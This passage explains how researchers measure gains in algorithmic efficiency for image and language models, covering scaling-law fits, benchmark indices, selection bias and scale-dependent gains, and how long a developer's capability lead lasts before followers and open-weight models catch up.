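# Algorithmic efficiency in AI and how long a capability lead lasts

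## What it means for a capability to get cheaper and spread

Algorithmic efficiency in artificial intelligence (AI) measures how little computation developers need to bring a model to a given level of ability. It has climbed steeply for more than a decade. Chips have become cheaper over the same years, so the cost in dollars has fallen faster still. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation for that task about every nine months, a saving of roughly 40-fold over the four years. Chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, a further factor of four. Together, the two trends cut the cost roughly 160-fold,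 which explains most of the 200-fold fall.

As training gets cheaper, more organisations can afford it. The first developer to build a model with a new ability therefore loses its lead as others match it, often within months, and people can soon use the ability for a fraction of the original price. The length of the lead matters because several proposals for making advanced AI safe assume that a careful developer or government will have one to use. Researchers disagree about how fast the underlying trends are moving. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a yearly saving in training computation of 16-fold to 60-fold, compared with about 3-fold in an earlier standard estimate. Much of that gap arises because the estimates measure different things.

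### Training, running and compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Running the model after training is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks the model a question.

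Both activities use compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Many capable models need far less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its September 2025 model, V3.2-Exp, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 4% of 10^26.

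Training cost used to be a fair proxy for the total cost of a capability, but it is a worse one now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers have made large gains with techniques that use more computing power on intermediate steps before the model gives its final answer. A model that relies on these techniques can be expensive to run even if it was cheap to train.

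### Benchmarks and indices

Claiming that a capability has become cheaper requires a way to tell whether two models have the same capability. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops distinguishing the leading models once they all score close to 100%, which often happens within a year or two of its release. Two organisations therefore each combine many benchmarks into a single index, and most of the evidence on efficiency and capability leads relies on one of these indexes.

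Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100% and α expresses how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so only about a fifth of the possible pairs. That is enough, because models that took several tests link the tests to one another, and a 2023 model can share a scale with a 2026 model that never sat the same exam.

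Only differences between models are meaningful on this scale, because adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Using one number per model is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Anthropic's models do better on a coding benchmark than the fit predicts and worse on a benchmark that involves images.

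The other index, the Intelligence Index, is a plain weighted average from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in the current version, in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The average depends directly on which tests are in it, and Artificial Analysis changes the tests whenever the best models come close to mastering them.

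After such a re-basing, the same score represents a different level of ability. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the top score dropped from 73 to 50 in January 2026 because the new tests were harder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when Artificial Analysis (2026) published its result on 9 June 2026, and 60 on the next version a week later. Comparing scores across versions can be very misleading. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the September 2025 version, a point more than Claude Fable 5 scored nine months later, yet its ECI score is 145 and Claude Fable 5's is 162, a gap of more than a year of frontier progress.

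Artificial Analysis also does not re-score every old model. On 2 November 2026, after another re-basing, Raschka (2026) found new totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that have an Artificial Analysis page. Globaia, which runs a public chart of AI progress, switched to the ECI for this reason. ECI scores also change, though less, because Epoch recalculates them as new results arrive. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, went from 138.8 in an older Epoch AI table to 141.1 in the data of September 2026, a difference equal to about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Below, "a fixed capability level" means a fixed score on one version of one scale.

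### Open-weight and closed models

Who can use a capability depends on how its developer releases the model. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download the parameters ("weights") of an open-weight model and run it.

The difference between closed and open-weight models matters most when something goes wrong. A closed model can quickly become unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did within a week of its launch. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and people who download one can remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Open weights also let people use a capability in places where no developer sells it. In August 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, from the Chinese company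 Alibaba, matched the Intelligence Index score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model OpenAI had released in July. Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters and runs on his laptop.

### Four quantities

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains algorithmic efficiency with a graph of capability against training compute. For any given method, the line slopes upward because more compute produces more capability. A better method shifts the line to the left. The same capability then takes less compute, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and the same compute produces more capability, which they call the performance effect. Two of the four quantities below correspond to these effects.

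*Frontier efficiency* is how much more today's best methods would achieve with a given amount of compute than the best methods of an earlier date. It affects how fast the most advanced models will improve. *Catch-up efficiency* is the yearly fall in the minimum training compute needed to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. It affects how many organisations can train such a model themselves. The *price of a fixed capability level* is the least a user must pay on a given date for a model to perform a task at a set score. The *lag* is the time between the first model reaching a capability level and a follower's model matching it.

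An invented example shows how they can differ. In January a company, the leader, trains a model with 100 units of compute. The model scores 50 on an index whose scale stays fixed, and the leader charges $1.00 per task. The next January a smaller company, the follower, releases a model that also scores 50, was trained with 10 units, and is priced at 20 cents per task. That same month the leader trains a new model, again with 100 units but with methods improved over the year, and it scores 60. The leader's engineers estimate from their old experiments that the previous year's methods would have needed 300 units to reach 60.

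| Quantity | What one compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier efficiency | 300 units with the old methods, 100 with the new, both for a score of 60 | 3-fold a year |
| Catch-up efficiency | 100 units, then 10, both for a score of 50 | 10-fold a year |
| Price of a fixed capability level | $1.00 per task, then $0.20, both for a score of 50 | 5-fold a year |
| Lag | The dates on which the two companies reached 50 | 12 months |

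All four results describe the same year and the same two companies. The 3-fold figure is the least certain, because nobody trained the 300-unit model and the engineers had to extrapolate. Calculating catch-up efficiency takes only release dates, scores and compute estimates, but it can exceed frontier efficiency for reasons that have little to do with better algorithms. The follower knew that a score of 50 was possible, and it may have trained its model on the leader's outputs (distillation), in which case its 10 units leave out the 100 that the leader had already used. The price depends on the cost of running the models, on chips, and on each company's profit margin, so there is no reason for it to fall by the same factor as training compute.

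If a wealthy rival had matched the score of 50 in May, using 100 units and charging $1.00, the lag would be four months instead of twelve, and the other three numbers would stay the same. Alternatively, if the leader had released a smaller model in July that scored 50 for 20 cents, the price would have fallen fivefold before any rival caught up.

Something close to the second case happened in July 2026. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the cheapest model with an Intelligence Index score of 51, at $0.32 per task. Within about a week, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna offered the same score at $0.21, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The price fell by a third because OpenAI, one of the leaders, undercut a follower.

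These quantities are easy to confuse because they often come in the same units. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) opens with three figures of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold a year. One is based on training compute, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is based on the prices of open models, with the falling cost of hardware divided out. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three measurements of the same quantity would be.

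### Why safety plans need the lag

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, to appear first in models from the developers that spend most on compute, and to reach others as efficiency improves. They argue that how well society can protect itself then depends on the time between when a harmful capability is discovered and when irresponsible people get it. A government preparing defences needs an estimate of that time in months, and so does a leading developer that intends to slow down and work on safety while it is still ahead. As the example shows, they can't work this out from a 5-fold fall in price unless somebody also records who was selling and when each seller first reached that level of capability.

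*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as D − T, where D is the date a follower releases a model with a certain score and T is the earliest date any closed model scored as high. By this definition, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored nine points higher, so matching the older model had not ended the lead.

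How long a lead lasts also depends on the follower. GPT-5 reached 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and Google matched it a little over three months later. DeepSeek came within a point in April 2026, well inside the margin of error, and clearly passed 150 at the end of July. Its lag was therefore eight and a half months or nearly twelve, depending on whether the April score counts as a match. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their measured lag too short.

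The lag also depends on the ability being measured. On the general ECI, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months in October, and this figure is the more relevant one for planning defences against AI-assisted hacking.

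## How progress in training efficiency is measured

Frontier efficiency is the hardest of the four quantities to measure because it depends on a training run that nobody carried out, such as the 300-unit run in the earlier example. Researchers have to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed.

In symbols, let F_old(P) be the compute that the older methods need to reach performance P, and F_new(P) the compute that the newer methods need. The compute-equivalent gain is

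gain(P) = F_old(P) ÷ F_new(P).

A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half as much compute to reach the same performance. Researchers measure gains both for single inventions and for all the changes between two dates combined. Frontier efficiency is the gain between the best methods of two dates, measured at the performance the newer methods reach on a given compute budget. Multiplying a run's actual compute by the gain gives its *effective compute*, so if the leader has a gain of 3, its 100 units of actual compute count as 300 units of effective compute.

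If older methods reached P long ago, F_old is known, and researchers can measure the gain directly. This gain is catch-up efficiency, which equals frontier efficiency only if the new methods save the same factor of compute at every performance level. Distillation clearly doesn't meet this condition. Epoch AI points out that a developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP can distil that model to reproduce its abilities with less compute, but can't use distillation to get more ability out of the same 10^25 FLOP.

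### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held performance fixed at the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image-recognition program of 2012. They used re-implementations of later open-source designs to see how little compute each needed to reach that accuracy from scratch. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, and efficiency had grown 1.7-fold a year.

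Part of the 44-fold reduction in training compute came from fewer passes through the training images, and part from fewer operations per pass. The reduction would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had made only 62 passes. Every estimate of this kind depends on a baseline, and a baseline trained for longer than necessary makes later progress look faster.

Hernandez and Brown also found faster gains over shorter periods, listed in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 4-fold a year. In the board game Go, the program AlphaZero matched its predecessor with 8 times less compute after one year. In the video game Dota 2, the saving was 5-fold in three months. That would be 625-fold over a year, but two systems released three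 months apart are a poor basis for a yearly rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a formula instead of a single reference model. They fitted it to about a hundred image classifiers, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, and estimated that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction per year. Their 95% confidence interval is 4 to 25 months, or 8-fold to 1.4-fold per year, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also compared how much algorithms and compute contributed to better accuracy, and found them roughly equally important. For this they used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages what each factor contributes over every order in which the factors could be added.

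### A scaling law for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Their result is the source of the 3-fold annual gain in training efficiency that later researchers treat as the standard figure.

Ho and colleagues measure performance by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model's loss, L, is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next, and perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers have reported perplexity on the same few texts for many years, so old and new models can be compared. Ho and colleagues used Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles known as WikiText. They gathered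 results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves, which gave them 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with a known perplexity, publication date, number of parameters N and number of training tokens D.

They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that remains however large the model grows. The second term shrinks as developers add parameters, and the third shrinks as they add text. Ho and colleagues then added time. They assumed that algorithmic progress makes each parameter and each token worth more every year, at constant rates a and d:

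N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y0)),

where Y is the publication date and Y0 a reference year. N_eff and D_eff take the place of N and D in the scaling law. Since training compute F is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates:

F_eff = F × e^((a + d)(Y − Y0)).

The compute needed to reach a fixed loss therefore halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + d) years. Because a and d are the same for models of every size, this compute falls at the same rate at every level of performance, so frontier efficiency and catch-up efficiency are equal by construction.

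Ho and colleagues tried around 90 variants of this formula. They tested each by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing one. Their preferred variant omits E, which they could not estimate precisely from their data, and has an R² of 0.91 on the held-out models, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

In Ho and colleagues' fitted model, loss on a logarithmic scale falls by 0.036 a year through better use of data and by 0.040 for each unit increase in ln D, so d = 0.036 ÷ 0.040 = 0.90. The corresponding values for parameters are 0.004 and 0.068, so a = 0.06. The sum is 0.96, which gives a halving time of ln 2 ÷ 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Their median, from refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data, is 8.4 months. The yearly factor is 2 raised to the number of halvings in a year, or 2^(12/8.4) = 2.7. Rounding the halving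 time to eight months gives 2.8, hence "roughly 3-fold".

Almost all of the gain in this example comes from data, which would mean that newer methods get far more out of each token. But Ho and colleagues trust only the sum of the two yearly terms, which was positive in about 95% of the resamples. Neither term differs significantly from zero by itself, because the fit can offset a change in one with a change in the other.

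Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold if the halving time is 7.5 months, but only about 7,000-fold if it is 8.4 months. Ho and colleagues caution that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, although early researchers could hardly have trained models large enough to reveal one. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Using Shapley values, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger scale and 5–40% to algorithms, a smaller share for algorithms than in image recognition.

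As a cross-check, "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" looked for later models that matched an older one with less compute, much as Hernandez and Brown had done. The compute needed halved every 15 months when the older model was Megatron-LM and every 6 months when it was GPT-2, though both date from 2019. The paper also estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. This equals nearly two years of average progress but is far below the 61-fold gain measured in translation, which is a different task and includes any other improvements made over three years.

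### Why the interval widened

In both abstracts, the central estimate of the halving time is about eight months. The range is 5 to 14 months in the preprint and 2 to 22 months in the version published in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. These ranges correspond to yearly efficiency gains of 1.8-fold to 5-fold and 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

The headline ranges differ mostly because they include different kinds of uncertainty. The preprint's headline range assumes the preferred formula is correct and shows how much the answer moves when the sample of models changes. The preprint also gives a wider range of 1.5 to 17.6 months, pooled across its ten best formulas, but not in the abstract. For the conference, Ho and colleagues redid the calculation on updated data and put the pooled range first: 1.7 to 22.5 months, with a median of 7.5. The preferred formula alone now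 gave 6.1 months, with a range of 3.3 to 11.3. The wide range is labelled a 90% interval in the abstract and a 95% interval in the body of the paper. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates in it, but it is still the better summary because nobody knows which formula is right.

### Teams with better methods choose different budgets

Even the wide range rests on an assumption that all the formulas share. Ho and colleagues treat the quality of methods as a function of the date alone, as if every team in a given year were equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that teams differ, and that a team decides how much compute and data to use after it has seen, in small experiments, how good its methods are. Leaving out the parameter term and E for simplicity, the true relationship is

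ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y0) − β ε,

where ε measures how much better a team's methods are than the average for that year. Ho and colleagues' fit has no ε, so the effect of good methods ends up in the estimate of β, the value of more data. The rate of progress is β_year ÷ β, so an error in β carries straight into it.

The direction of the error depends on whether teams with better methods spend more or less. If the best-funded teams also have the best methods, the fit attributes gains from those methods to scale, so β comes out too high and progress looks slower than it was. But a company with much better algorithms may be able to release the leading model after a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a bigger one. Good methods then go with small budgets, so β comes out too low and progress looks too fast. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates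 from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The fit returned 16.5% when the correlation between data size and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much teams differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill finds it hard to know which case is real, but notes that experiments varying only the scale, with the method fixed, give a β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 study. If the experimental value is right, the estimated growth rate is about nine times too high. In the worked example, d would drop from 0.90 to 0.10, and data efficiency would improve by 10% a year instead of 2.5-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

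A ninefold correction is probably too large. About 80% of the models with known compute in the 2024 study used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which Ho and colleagues found it hard to tell a high exponent from a low one. An older scaling law has an exponent close to theirs. Their direct comparisons with GPT-2 and Megatron-LM, which don't use β, give halving times of 6 to 15 months, whereas a 10% yearly improvement would mean about seven years. A smaller bias in either direction is still quite possible.

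### Measuring the value of compute within model families

One way round the problem is to estimate the value of compute only from models that share a recipe. Ho and colleagues do this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the capability scores C that they calculate from many benchmarks at once. They assume

C = k × ln F + b,

where k is the capability that more compute buys and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Developers often release a family of models of different sizes, trained with the same methods on the same kind of data. Within such a family b is constant, so the slope of capability against compute gives k without any confusion between big budgets and good methods.

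Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for three model families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds 0.39 on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They used this average to calculate b for the other models, excluding distilled ones, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable. This implies a yearly efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold.

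The answer changes a great deal with the family that supplies k:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The sensitivity is so high because k enters twice. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(yearly gain) = (yearly rise in C) ÷ k − (yearly rise in ln F).

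When k is smaller, compute growth explains less of the improvement in capability, so more of it is attributed to b, and each unit of b corresponds to a larger saving in compute. Switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 lowers k by 40% and multiplies the estimate by five.

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but could not find a reason to exclude it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that Meta trained the small, medium and large models of that family on the same body of text, which may explain the result. The largest model had little text for its size, so the extra compute improved its ability less than it could have. If this is the explanation, the family's k is too low to represent normal scaling, and 20-fold is too high.

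Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this bias by calculating the least compute that would have given each model the same loss with the best balance of parameters and text. Their estimate uses the same rearranged formula but measures ability by the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Using slopes from Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, they estimated a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. They warn that these two model families may not represent the rest. Still, their method removes from the slope the bias that Whitfill had objected to in the 2024 fit, and it also gives a gain of several-fold a year.

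Ho and colleagues also ran their calculation on the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not these were the most capable. This raised the estimated gain to 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3-fold to 40-fold. This version better fits the definition of frontier efficiency, which compares the best methods of two dates. It is also more sensitive to bad data, because a model whose compute has been underestimated will look unusually efficient and is likely to be selected. Both versions assume that k is constant over time and at every scale, which scaling experiments call into question.

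### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Developers then use post-training to turn this text predictor into a useful assistant. Since late 2024, post-training has included training in step-by-step reasoning. The 2024 estimate leaves out all gains from post-training. According to Epoch AI, single post-training techniques usually have compute-equivalent gains of 5-fold to 30-fold, and early reasoning models gained about 10-fold on tests of science and mathematics. Anthropic has informally estimated the yearly gain from post-training at 3-fold, without publishing its reasoning.

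The two 2025 studies do better here because they score finished models. But they can't isolate the effect of post-training, since developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Compute estimates that leave out some post-training also make models look more efficient than they are.

The formulas also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text, since both reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, while keeping the total amount of training data the same, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That is a fall of about a third with no change in algorithm, whereas a year of progress in their fit lowers perplexity by only about 10%. They expect such effects to distort the results for a few models but not the long-run trend, because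 most models in their data were trained on large, general collections of text.

Epoch AI's February 2026 guide, by a co-author of the 2024 study, gives data a much larger role. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Over that period, developers went from training on loosely filtered web pages to training on heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. Epoch AI therefore prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress". It also attributes part of the measured gain to a few innovations that save more compute in larger runs.

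Converted to a common unit, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7-fold | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on images | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
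| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The higher figures come from the studies that score finished language models, as one would expect if post-training adds to the gains. Epoch AI thinks progress may also have sped up. Some of the increase may not be real, because developers tune models to the benchmarks, but Epoch AI expects this to inflate the estimates only slightly.

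The 10-fold figure is a judgement that allows for post-training, and its range is an 80% interval, while the ranges above it are 95% intervals. Epoch AI estimates a smaller gain, 2-fold to 5-fold a year, from a simple comparison of two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The remaining uncertainty about the yearly rate of efficiency gains compounds over time. A developer whose compute budget stayed flat for three years would have 27 times its original effective compute if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, and 1,000 times if it improved 10-fold.

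## Why measured efficiency gains depend on the scale of training

Most of the estimates above assume that a new method cuts compute by the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to check.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) of the compute C that the old method uses, so the gain can vary with the size of the run. If f(C) is 2 at every C, the gain is *scale-invariant*, and everyone who adopts the method halves their compute. If f(C) is 2 at 10^18 FLOP and 20 at 10^24, the gain is *scale-dependent*. A university group whose run took 10^18 FLOP with the old method then needs half as much compute, while a large company whose run took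 10^24 needs 95% less.

Gundlach and colleagues used this distinction to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study extrapolated for 2012 to 2023. They traced most of the gain they could explain to two scale-dependent changes.

### Swapping parts in a small Transformer

They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters built from current components. They then swapped in one older component at a time, retrained the model, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A model with that loss is weak, with a perplexity of about 200.

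| Component | Older version | Newer version | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) | after each block | before each block | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD | AdamW | 1.67-fold |
| Position encoding (marks the order of the tokens) | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
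| Learning-rate schedule (how the size of the adjustments changes during training) | several | cosine decay | under 1.05-fold |

These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute, but it needed only 1.33 times less. They found a similar gap when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017 and reads text one token after another. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They attribute this to the older parts working well together, so that one old part does more harm in a modern model than it did alongside the other old parts.

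Because measured gains depend on the scale of training, adding up published improvements overestimates total progress. The total for such small models is 76-fold, about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold, even with generous allowances from the literature for improvements they can't test (2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better text and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens).

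### Two gains that grow

To see what happens at larger scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at many sizes and fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. For the two to have equal loss, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067 = 1.39. An LSTM therefore needs about 24 times more compute to match a Transformer run that is ten times larger, and the Transformer's advantage rises 2.4-fold. The direct measurements follow this pattern, with a gap of 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a stricter threshold. The Retro Transformer's exponent is 0.089, close to the modern one, so the smaller improvements stay roughly constant with scale.

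The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, recommended that developers with more compute spend most of the increase on a bigger model and little on more text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute saved by this correction from Chinchilla's scaling law, without training any models. Their formula gives a saving of 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18-fold at 10^24. The mistake wasted little compute while models were small, which may be why it went uncorrected for two years.

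At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023, the move from LSTM to Transformer accounts for 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. Together these make about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. (The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the ICML conference still gives an earlier total of 6,930.)

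### How far the curves can be trusted

The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the runs stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs. The figure is accurate only if the fitted lines hold for another four or five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total efficiency gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also warn that researchers have published little on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might bring LSTMs closer to Transformers.

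Other experiments support this at larger scale, though with smaller effects. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made Transformers deeper during training. The efficiency gain was 1.55-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7-fold at 10^25. They tested their curve by training a model with eight times more compute than any used in the fit, and the result matched their prediction.

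Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, also gain with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a flat 2-fold saving. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and found that the saving grows with compute and exceeds 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP for a well-chosen design. Their pilot model, with 0.85 billion active parameters, slightly outperformed a conventional model with 6.1 billion trained on the same text. Replacing the 2-fold saving with a 7-fold one would close over half of the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale, but 7-fold is too generous for a period that ends in 2023, because the better designs came later.

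Efficiency gains can also shrink as models grow. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compared optimisers across model sizes. Two of them saved more compute at larger sizes, while the advantage of Muon, a popular recent optimiser, got smaller.

### Progress without a new idea

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, a developer's measured gain can change even when its algorithms don't. Suppose a developer switches from LSTMs to Transformers for a run of 10^18 FLOP, where the fitted curves put the gain at about 90-fold. Over the next six years, it changes only its training compute, which grows tenfold every two years.

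| Year | Compute used | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the year-0 Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 9 × 10^19 | 90-fold | none |
| 2 | 10^19 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 220-fold | none |
| 4 | 10^20 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 540-fold | none |
| 6 | 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,300-fold | none |

Measured improvement in algorithms is 56% a year with the LSTM as the baseline and zero with the Transformer as the baseline, and both calculations are correct. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency grew 63% a year relative to LSTMs but didn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers.

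It is less clear whether this explains the 2024 estimate. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* noted that the study's data include many models from after 2018. If later Transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should have found no progress among them. That is right in principle, but the commenter added that compute and date rise together so closely in the data that the fit can't separate their effects well. Epoch AI, which attributes the efficiency gains to both scale dependence and better data, notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale does.

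### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the popular yearly rates lump together several different things. He says he has never trained a language model, and he revised the post heavily after criticism.

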